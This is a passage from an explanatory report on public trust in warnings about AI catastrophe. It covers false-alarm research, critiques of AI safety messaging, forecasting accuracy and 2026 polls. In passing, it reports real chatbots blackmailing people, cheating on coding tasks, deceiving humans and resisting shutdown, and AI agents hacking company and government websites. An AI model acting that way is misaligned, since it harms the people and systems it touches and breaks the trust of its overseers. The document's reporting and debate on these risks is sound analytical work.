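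Lim and colleagues found no sign that false alarms made people complacent. They surveyed 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states in 2016 and compared the answers with the record of warnings in each person's county. On average, almost nine in ten local warnings had been false alarms, and about 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. People believed the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the real one. Neither the real rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action.

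People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Perhaps they paid more attention to all warnings, so they noticed the false ones and acted on the rest.

These results are hard to reconcile. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which are more reliable than people's memories of what they did in a storm. But they couldn't observe whether the victims had ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may have been more dangerous for reasons they didn't account for. An earlier national survey of 804 people, which Lim and colleagues review, found that a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict what residents thought the rate was, but did predict whether they took protective action. People may respond to a history of false alarms without knowing how many there were.

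The effort needed to follow a warning may also matter. Walking to an inner room takes a few minutes, while leaving town can take a day. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, residents used to evacuate to high ground when an alarm sounded, but stopped after a series of false alarms. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up," according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Yet most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane evacuate again the next time, according to research LeClerc cites.

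Explaining what caused a false alarm may help preserve trust. LeClerc notes that people tolerate false alarms better when they can recognize the cause, and the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) advises agencies to be transparent to reduce skepticism. That fits the response to the nuclear managers who admitted their warning system was faulty.

### Why a warning can go unfulfilled without being wrong

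The road-salting game shows how an adviser can be right to warn about something that probably won't happen. A precaution is worth taking when the chance of harm is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. For salt, that is $1,000 divided by $5,000, or 20 percent. If a disaster would cost a hundred times as much as preventing it, a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. An adviser who correctly identified a hundred unrelated dangers, each with a chance of just over 1 percent, and warned about all of them should expect about 99 not to happen.

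The same applies to a typical machine learning researcher in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, who put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. That researcher expects humanity to survive, so survival wouldn't refute the estimate.

Years without a disaster should still reduce trust in people who warned of one, by an amount that depends on what they predicted. Suppose a listener is equally inclined to believe two forecasters, one who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5 percent a year and one who puts it at 0.1 percent. The listener's confidence in the more worried forecaster should fall from 50 to 49 percent after one quiet year, and to about 38 percent after ten. If the worried forecaster had said 90 percent a year, a single quiet year should reduce that confidence to 9 percent. People who attach confident dates to their forecasts about AI therefore deserve to lose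 much more credibility when the dates pass than people who warn of a small chance.

Many warnings about AI are also conditional. MIRI expects disaster if someone builds superintelligence, so nobody can test that claim until someone does. Until then, people can only test what MIRI has said about how soon it might happen.

A successful warning can remove the evidence that would justify it. If governments restricted AI and no catastrophe followed, nobody would know whether the restrictions had prevented one. Supporters would credit the restrictions, and opponents would call the warning a false alarm. The students deciding whether to salt roads didn't have this problem, because salting a road doesn't change the temperature, so they could always see afterward whether they had needed the salt.

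Audiences have several reasons to side with the opponents. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, they can't see how likely it was. LeClerc describes research in which people who were told about a rare event tended to overestimate its importance, while those who experienced repeated chances for it to happen came to treat it as less likely than it was. Someone who has heard about AI catastrophe for ten years while using increasingly helpful chatbots has a lot of experience of the catastrophe not happening.

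People may also stop believing a warning if the hazard doesn't arrive soon. Black and Ashley (2011) describe research by Simmons and Sutter, who found that tornado deaths fell most when people had 10 to 15 minutes' notice. With longer notice, deaths were higher than with no warning at all, possibly because people decided the warning was a false alarm when no tornado appeared. A warning about AI may come years before the event it describes, and the event may never happen.

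Stating a small probability openly doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In LeClerc's earlier road-salting experiments, salting was worthwhile even when the chance of a freeze was only about 17 to 23 percent. At those levels, students who saw the probability salted less than those who saw only a temperature forecast. They seem to have thought the probability, though accurate, was too low to act on. Some listeners will probably hear a 5 percent chance of extinction as a 95 percent chance that everything will be fine, even though a 5 percent chance would justify very expensive precautions.

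### When scientists recommend a policy

People who warn of a hazard usually want something done about it, but many scientists worry that saying what should be done will make them look like campaigners. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this concern in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and randomly varied what he wrote.

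In the most neutral of the six versions, Wilson reported a scientific finding. In three others, he described the risks of climate change, discussed arguments for and against possible policies, or called for action without naming a policy. In the last two, he recommended a specific policy, either limiting carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants or building more nuclear power plants.

Only the call for nuclear power clearly reduced Wilson's credibility. His credibility was about equally high in the other five versions, including the one about coal, and none of the posts significantly changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

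Listeners therefore don't seem to trust scientists less just for taking a position. A call for nuclear power may also have surprised people who expected a climate scientist to sound like an environmentalist. Surprise usually helps a speaker, but it didn't here, perhaps because many participants disliked nuclear power. Wood had suspected that surprise doesn't help when listeners find the position unacceptable.

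The experiment had only about 200 people per version, so it could have missed small losses of credibility. Participants also read one post from a stranger, which is unlike following a scientist who has campaigned for years.

Later research suggests that public campaigning can divide an audience even when its average opinion barely changes. Matthew Motta (2018) surveyed Americans around the time of the March for Science, a series of demonstrations in April 2017, and found that liberals' opinions of scientists improved after the march while conservatives' got worse. However, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2021) found that most citizens they surveyed in Germany and the United States supported policy advocacy by climate researchers.

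An AI researcher who describes a danger and calls for action on it probably won't lose much trust. The effect of calling for a worldwide ban on superintelligence is harder to predict, because it depends on whether listeners see the ban as more like limiting pollution from coal or more like building a nuclear plant nearby.

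## The charge of one-sidedness against AI safety speakers, and the replies

A researcher who calls for a ban on superintelligence will meet opponents who question the speaker as well as the ban. They say that AI companies warn of catastrophe to advertise their products, that rich donors bought the message, that the theory can't be proved wrong, and that believers have collected arguments for only one side. The accusers, who have little in common, include technology journalists, AI investors, the founders of an AI startup and a forecaster who takes the danger seriously himself. If true, each accusation would justify discounting the message in a different way.

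### Warnings as advertising

As OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares, Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that AI companies need enormous sums of money, and that a technology capable of ending civilization sounds worth investing in. Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, allows that the risks may be real. But he thinks the warnings help sell AI, "intentional or not," because the most valuable companies in history have to look as if they own the most powerful technology in history.

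His own research on television commercials doesn't fit this very well. He studied more than 70 advertisements for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurship. AI commercials show the products organizing book clubs and writing fan letters for children. Companies that advertise to customers evidently don't think warnings of extinction will attract them. Investors may respond differently, but showing that would take evidence about investors.

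Other critics are blunter. Tenbarge (2026) described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic" in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*. Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI impress investors, while the greater threat is the damage AI companies do to the environment.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) accused AI companies of using fear to distract regulators. He heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions. He recalled that American tobacco executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to delay regulation by calling for more research. AI executives, he argued, instead talk about disasters that haven't happened, which makes the harms already happening look small. He cited American and European policy documents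 from 2016 and 2021 that discussed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Moments later she praised voluntary rules designed by the industry, and within months, by Kayser-Bril's account, she was pushing to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

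The order of events doesn't show that talk of extinction weakened the law. Ordinary lobbying, or fear of falling behind the United States, could also have weakened it. Kayser-Bril makes a stronger point when he says that the executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause kept building AI. Elon Musk, for example, launched his own AI company within months. But Kayser-Bril notes that the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a catastrophe. If frightening people were good business, it is odd that no earlier industry had tried it.

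The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complained mainly that journalists defer to the industry. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Ball blames this deference on a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, which he thinks Silicon Valley cultivated and now seems to believe. Yet Ball himself traces the warnings to older sources, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the companies didn't invent the story, though they may have amplified it.

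Many people who warn about AI, including Bengio and the staff of MIRI, have no product to sell. Several of the people with the most to sell have played down the danger, though they would have had strong reason to stress it if fear helped sell AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

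Sam Altman's record also doesn't fit the advertising theory well. In 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, when OpenAI was selling one of the most popular products in the world, he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct. A critic can answer that a new company needs attention more than a famous one does, and that Altman dropped the subject once it threatened to bring regulation.

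Warnings also give a company's opponents something to use in court. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing or releasing new models. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the complaint relies partly on the companies' own statements that AI could destroy humanity. However, the plaintiffs also sued Meta, whose chief executive dismisses the danger, so dismissing it gives little legal protection. Nobody at OpenAI in 2015 could have foreseen this particular lawsuit, so it is weak evidence of how much the early warnings seemed likely to hurt the company.

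The charge that AI safety warnings are advertising gives listeners a reason to discount warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic. It gives them much less reason to discount Bengio or MIRI, unless they agree with Ball that the industry has shaped what everyone else believes.

### Paid creators on both sides

Investors and political allies of the industry say money is behind the safety groups' message. David Sacks, formerly the White House's top AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology. The investor Marc Andreessen called the movement's inner circle "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money." Both men have interests of their own, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI and Sacks recently launched a super PAC.

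There is certainly money. The table shows the main known arrangements with creators, including one from the industry's side.

| Program | Terms for creators | Known money or reach |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI sponsorships | Paid videos on the creators' own channels | 1.6 million and 1.8 million views for two videos |
| Future of Life Institute media accelerator | Funding for projects about AI safety | $100,000 a month planned |
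| Frame Fellowship | Eight weeks of support, with 60% of output about AI's effects on society | About a dozen fellows |
| Plz Don't Kill Us | A month's free lodging, with one short video a day on any subject | Nearly 60 creators |
| Build American AI | Videos about China and AI, with sample scripts | $5,000 a video offered |

Andreessen was reacting to Plz Don't Kill Us, a July 2026 bootcamp in Berkeley that MIRI partly funded. According to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, participants had to post a video of at least 15 seconds by midnight every day or leave the program. The organizers tried hard to convince them that they didn't have to mention AI. The most popular video was a joke about a woman who texts her ex-boyfriend. One organizer, a MIRI employee who goes by keltan, hoped the program would earn more views per dollar than advertising and build connections with successful creators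 whom the organizers could call on later.

Ronny Fernandez, who cofounded the bootcamp, said he would encourage anyone who wanted to make a video arguing against taking existential risk seriously. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and saw none that argued this. Participants were free to disagree, but the organizers had picked them, and many had applied because they admired Fernandez's cofounder, a writer known as Aella. Fernandez acknowledged that people who think the organizers are cool have an incentive to agree with them. The reporter's observation deserves more weight than it would from Andreessen, because Transformer is not hostile to the movement. Its publisher runs a fellowship for journalists that the article lists among earlier efforts to inform the public about AI.

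Not all of the bootcamp's output was bad news about AI. Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator, drew more than 6 million views with a video correcting false claims about how much water data centers use. The video would not have helped a campaign to make people dislike AI for any reason at all.

The industry also pays creators. Leading the Future, a super PAC, has raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments from AI executives and investors, according to *The Influence Machine*. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the super PAC's nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, would spend millions on ads for federal regulation in place of state laws. In April 2026 a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers with left-leaning audiences $5,000 per video for a Build American AI campaign. One sample script ended, "In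 the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

The sponsors of an influencer campaign wanted creators to warn that China's progress in AI threatened American jobs, data privacy and national security, according to International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The campaign didn't disclose who was paying. After the journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed it in *WIRED*, the Tech Oversight Project, which opposes the industry, drew attention to it in a press release, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). So the industry's allies will also pay for alarming messages about AI, provided the messages are about Chinese AI.

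It is hard to say which side spends more. Much of Leading the Future's money is for elections, while, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, donors worried about AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on nonprofits and grants. Both sides are well funded and both pay creators, so viewers can't judge which side is right from the fact that a creator was paid. It matters more whether viewers know about the payment, because they can correct only for a sponsor they know about, even if they correct too little, as Cain's estimators did with the coin jars.

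Some creators who accept sponsorship from AI safety groups keep their own opinions. Hank Green made a paid video with ControlAI but still doubts that AI will kill everyone. In unsponsored videos on his personal channel, he has interviewed critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A blogger at fromjason.xyz nonetheless criticized his AI video and described the Center for AI Safety as a billionaire-funded lobbying group whose goals conveniently match those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

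### A theory that nothing could disprove

In November 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate human work, attacked the argument for AI catastrophe itself in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They chose the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to a standard version of that argument. They have a stake in the debate, since their critics say Mechanize's work will destroy the world.

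Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that AIs trained by anything like current methods will end up with goals very different from human ones, and that once these AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a murderous superintelligence, but they want a theory that also makes predictions about today's systems, so that it could turn out to be wrong. They found parables instead. The chapter on why AIs will have alien goals has about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but cites almost no research on real systems.

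The book's online appendix does offer evidence, listing six kinds of misbehavior by real chatbots, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and an antisemitic outburst in which one called itself "MechaHitler." Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory of "alien drives" predicts such cases. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human failings.

Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to chatbots' friendly behavior, because companies train them to seem friendly whatever is going on inside them. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Most possible reasons for sharing cookies might be sinister, but nobody believes a coworker has such a motive without specific evidence.

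The critics' objection is a good one. If Yudkowsky and Soares count a chatbot's blackmail as evidence for the theory, they also have to count a chatbot that could have blackmailed someone and didn't as at least slight evidence against it.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's comparison between training an AI and evolution. Evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted, and the book predicts similar surprises from AI training. But evolution can change a brain only through genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think training is more like a child's upbringing, which has fairly predictable results. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

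They also deny that people will get only one chance to make superintelligence safe. They expect a long middle period in which AIs, like Microsoft today, are hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. Developers could find and fix problems during that time, much as OpenAI made its models more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people who worry about AI write, one reader argued that some dangerous behavior can't show up in weak systems. An AI that can't plan a deception won't attempt one, whatever its goals, so its good behavior proves little. The same reader complained that when researchers do provoke bad behavior in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial.

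Another reader thought "alien" goals were a distraction, because a selfish human with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous too. This reply supports the book's warning but leaves out part of its explanation. Not everyone on the forum sided with the book. One reader who had listened to podcasts with Yudkowsky and Soares also wanted them to focus more on empirical evidence.

Barnett and colleagues' own optimism is hard to test for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to succeed in patching weak systems and fail with the first one strong enough to defeat humanity, so both sides can say they would have predicted the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Their predictions should differ more for the systems between GPT-5 and that one. Swenson reported that AI agents hacked into companies and government websites in 2026. If such incidents become rarer as systems improve, that would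 support Barnett and colleagues, while incidents that keep getting worse despite developers' patches would count against them.

### Arguments collected by believers

In a 2023 essay, the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained how a community of honest people could end up with one-sided arguments. People who find the case for AI catastrophe absurd usually move on to other things, while those who find it convincing stay, and a few spend years improving the arguments and preparing answers to objections. A newcomer who raises an objection then meets someone who already has a reply. The community can win every such conversation without anyone weighing all the objections together.

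A member of Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, compared this to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so the defenders will often seem to have the better arguments. The same forecaster had noticed a similar imbalance in the debate over evolution and creationism, where the side with more resources was right. Such an imbalance therefore isn't evidence against a view, though it makes winning most of the arguments only weak evidence for it.

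Sempere also suspected that social pressure was partly why people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI. Drawing on his experience of a rationality camp, he wrote that separating people from their normal lives makes them more receptive to new ideas "whether they are right or wrong." Plz Don't Kill Us, where participants lived together in Berkeley for a month, would presumably have worried him. He called his essay a personal reaction to views that he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019 and that perhaps nobody still held.

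Rob Bensinger, who worked in research communications at MIRI, disagreed. When Sempere remarked that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" employed anyone to argue with him, Bensinger pointed to a long list he had published of reasons to worry less about AI. Another reader objected that one such list mattered little compared with everything MIRI had written about the danger. Bensinger replied that this left a pessimist no honest way to be believed, because people would suspect him of hiding the optimistic arguments if he gave mostly pessimistic ones, and would conclude that he couldn't be so pessimistic if he gave equal numbers of both.

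Bensinger also disputed the claim that incentives favored alarm. MIRI originally wanted to build advanced AI as fast as possible, then changed its mind. The investor Peter Thiel, one of its first big donors, stopped giving as the group grew more pessimistic. People in machine learning far outnumber those at MIRI and have obvious reasons to argue that their work is safe. Bensinger also thought that, after decades of debate, anyone could find the main arguments on both sides with a little extra searching.

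Bensinger's list is decent evidence that MIRI wasn't concealing what it knew, but Sempere hadn't accused it of that. Arguments can be one-sided without anyone conspiring, as when medieval theologians produced a great many proofs of God and few disproofs. Sempere said that experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments could still change his mind, and that he would discount vague arguments much more heavily. That seems sensible, because the selection of arguments does the most damage where they are hard to check. Listeners can also look up the other side, as Bensinger suggested, which has become easier since Barnett and colleagues wrote at length against the book.

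### Past alarms and forecasts

Critics also point to warnings that look foolish in hindsight. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fairly coherent paragraphs, and released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. Headlines described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

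OpenAI had been less certain than the headlines suggested, calling the decision an experiment and saying it wasn't sure the decision was right. Its worries were about spam and deception, so the episode is poor evidence about warnings of extinction. OpenAI was too worried about GPT-2 itself, but it had a reasonable idea of where the technology was going, since people later used more capable models to produce spam and fake articles in bulk.

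Hinton made a clearer mistake in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an article on a conservative website, used Hinton's admission of error to dispute predictions about AI's effect on jobs. Software did get much better at reading scans, but hospitals kept employing radiologists. Hinton was mainly wrong about what would follow from that progress.

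Some forecasters have also moved their dates. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years and, in one of two endings, kills them. By that November Kokotajlo was saying that "around 2030" was more likely. Critics saw this as a postponed doomsday. But the group had built the scenario around the single year they thought most likely, which was earlier than the midpoint of their forecasts, so they had thought from the start that AI would probably take longer to overtake people.

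Most forecasters have made the opposite mistake, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He compared predictions with about 18 months of progress. These are some of the results:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
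| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

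Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. By his account, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts despite later revisions.

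Todd cofounded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of AI, so this conclusion suits his side. However, he also scored his own failures, including his forecast that AI had only a 7 percent chance of solving such a mathematics problem by December 2027.

Forecasters' record also looks better when other people choose the questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most of its tests. Forecasters expected 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7 percent. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked predictions made by 352 AI scientists in 2016 about 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall. But Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, concluded that progress in language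 models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Together, these reviews contain more underestimates than overestimates, though the size of the error depends heavily on the question.

This record counters the claim that all talk of powerful AI is hype. It should also give listeners more trust in those who expected rapid progress, at least on how fast AI improves. It doesn't show that they are right about catastrophe, which requires AI to be uncontrollable as well as powerful. Even the economic effects have lagged behind the test scores. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

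In 2023, Sempere put the chance that people could build advanced, power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 40 percent, and the chance of doom at about 10 percent. If doom could come only from such systems, his figures imply that they would lead to it about 25 percent of the time. Someone who shared those views and then became certain that the systems were coming should raise their estimate of doom from 10 percent to about 25 percent. To go higher, they would need evidence that people would fail to control the systems, and a high score in mathematics isn't evidence of that.

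## What surveys and message tests show about AI warnings

Americans distrust many of the people who tell them how dangerous AI is. Even so, most Americans polled in September 2026 said AI might threaten humanity, just after several heads of AI companies had warned about it.

### Whom people trust about AI

In June 2025 Dror Walter and colleagues reported in *PNAS Nexus* that Americans thought less of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general. The researchers scored perceived bias separately from perceived prudence, meaning care about the consequences of one's work, and the difference came mainly from low prudence scores. People apparently doubt AI scientists more because they seem reckless than because they seem to slant their findings. That opinion could help researchers who warn about AI, since they often say their own field is moving too fast. But people rated AI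 scientists as a group, so the study didn't measure opinions of those who give warnings.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. About 70 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, while 52 percent expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth expected both. Nearly half thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only a quarter thought it was that risky for themselves.

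Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, asked more directly whom people trust for guidance on AI safety. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it benefits if the public wants them. Respondents most trusted AI researchers at universities and international bodies. They also trusted AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, though one in five respondents trusted nobody.

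People who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects were especially likely to trust nobody, at 30 percent. Many of them seem to have become worried without relying on someone they trusted, since people frightened mainly because they believed a particular group of experts would probably have named somebody.

The same survey sorted people by how much they knew about what AI can already do. Of the best-informed group, 79 percent called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of the least informed. The least informed also trusted AI companies' executives and engineers as much as university researchers. These results suit the sponsor, and the scoring may partly explain them. People scored higher if they knew that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Safety groups talk about both a lot, so the score may partly measure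 whether someone has heard and accepted their case.

University researchers may be the most trusted sources, but people mostly hear about AI on social media, in traditional news and from science communicators. A researcher's warning usually reaches them through someone who chose which researcher to quote.

AI companies do much worse. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that only 3 percent of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 percent had none. Only 27 percent trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to a Bentley University and Gallup poll reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Gallup (2026) noted that opinions had improved for two years before worsening in 2026, most of all among young adults.

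In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what AI companies are trying to achieve when they encourage people to use AI. The table shows the share who said yes to each aim.

| Companies encourage AI use to… | All adults | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 86% | 77% | 75% |
| Replace human workers | 78% | 86% | 74% | 74% |
| Make scientific and medical advances | 71% | 68% | 73% | 78% |
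| Make tasks easier for people | 68% | 63% | 70% | 72% |

At least 49 percent must have said that the companies want both power and scientific progress, because the shares who named each motive add up to 149 percent. Many Americans evidently think the companies have good aims as well as selfish ones. Liberals were the most suspicious, though large majorities of every group thought the companies wanted power.

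Opinions about the dangers of AI differ less by party than opinions about most political subjects. In the Wisconsin survey, about 85 percent of Republicans, Democrats and independents alike thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. Walter and colleagues found views of AI science less politicized than views of climate science. That may be changing. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). The White House changed parties in between, which may be part of the reason. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

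### Sincere, but not trusted

Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half of the 2,064 Americans in a *Politico* poll said AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it. Another 26 percent said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, and the remaining quarter or so gave neither answer. *Politico* commissioned the poll, dated September 13–15, 2026, days after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic made news and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for American AI companies to slow down together.

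The question offered sincerity and marketing as alternatives, but an executive could believe a warning and also enjoy the publicity. Some people who answered "genuinely believe" may agree with critics who say the warnings help sell AI whatever the speakers intend.

About three times as many Americans distrust AI leaders as think their warnings are marketing. Even if everyone who suspects marketing also distrusts the leaders, the two polls together imply that nearly half the public distrusts them for some other reason. Someone may think that Amodei means what he says about extinction but also that he wants power, or that he is reckless to build AI at all. Participants in the earlier experiment on aid workers similarly judged a man to be honest but biased.

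The same poll showed widespread fear of AI. Seventeen percent of respondents thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant, 26 percent called it moderate, and 22 percent saw little or no risk. Reporting on the poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) concluded that the public is by and large "buying what AI leaders are saying." But the poll didn't ask respondents where their opinions came from, so they may agree with AI leaders without having been persuaded by them.

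### Why people share the fears of leaders they distrust

Quinnipiac's poll found that 73 percent of Americans were worried about human survival and 74 percent distrusted the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47 percent must have held both views. If the two views were unrelated, about 54 percent would hold both. The published totals don't include the actual overlap, so they can't show whether people who distrust these leaders are more or less worried than others.

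Executives may have been believed because they seemed to be speaking against their own interests, as the mayoral candidate was when he criticized polluters in front of company workers. If so, fear should have grown after the warnings of September 2026. Polls from before and after are hard to compare because most asked different questions. Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that 27 percent of registered voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction.

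| Source | When people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jain | May 29–June 3 | 27% think extinction because of AI is likely |
| Anadolu Agency | September 13–15 | 37% see a significant risk, or near certainty, that AI could destroy humanity |
| Anadolu Agency | September 13–15 | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September (released September 30) | 73% are very or somewhat concerned about human survival |

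The two September polls differ by ten percentage points, although they were only about two weeks apart. People can also be "somewhat concerned" about something they think is very unlikely. Wording could explain the whole increase since June.

Questions that pollsters repeated are more useful, and the answers changed little. Quinnipiac found in September that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that the share who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, a change small enough that it could be chance. Neither question was about extinction, so fear of it could have grown more. Executives had also been warning about extinction since 2023, and anyone they persuaded then would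 already have been worried by 2026.

Fear of AI may instead come from ordinary worries that have little to do with executives. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults that ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Over the next ten years, 69 percent expected AI to harm personal privacy, 61 percent children's safety online and 58 percent employment. In the spring, however, 57 percent had expected AI to help medical research.

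*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report, found that 64 percent of Americans hold this view. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He doesn't need to trust an AI executive to worry about that. People who already think AI is developing too fast because of jobs or privacy may readily agree when a pollster mentions a larger danger.

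When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. So many of the 73 percent who are concerned about human survival may be thinking of criminals, governments or wars rather than the superintelligence MIRI warns about. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible, because people can fear both and still worry more about misuse.

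Jain's poll suggests that some people hold the belief in extinction rather loosely. It found that 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, but only 2 percent of voters both thought so and named AI as one of their two most important issues. That is about 7 percent of those who expect extinction, hardly more than the 6 percent of all voters who named AI. The others may think the danger is far off or that politicians can't do anything about it, or they may have been telling the pollster that they dislike AI.

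People may also fear AI *because* they distrust the companies. If a chemical company warned that its new plant could poison the town, residents who thought its managers were careless would be more alarmed than residents who trusted them. Americans have similar doubts about AI companies. Lange reports that 73 percent worry that the companies haven't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Walter and colleagues found that AI scientists got low ratings for prudence, and 86 percent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development.

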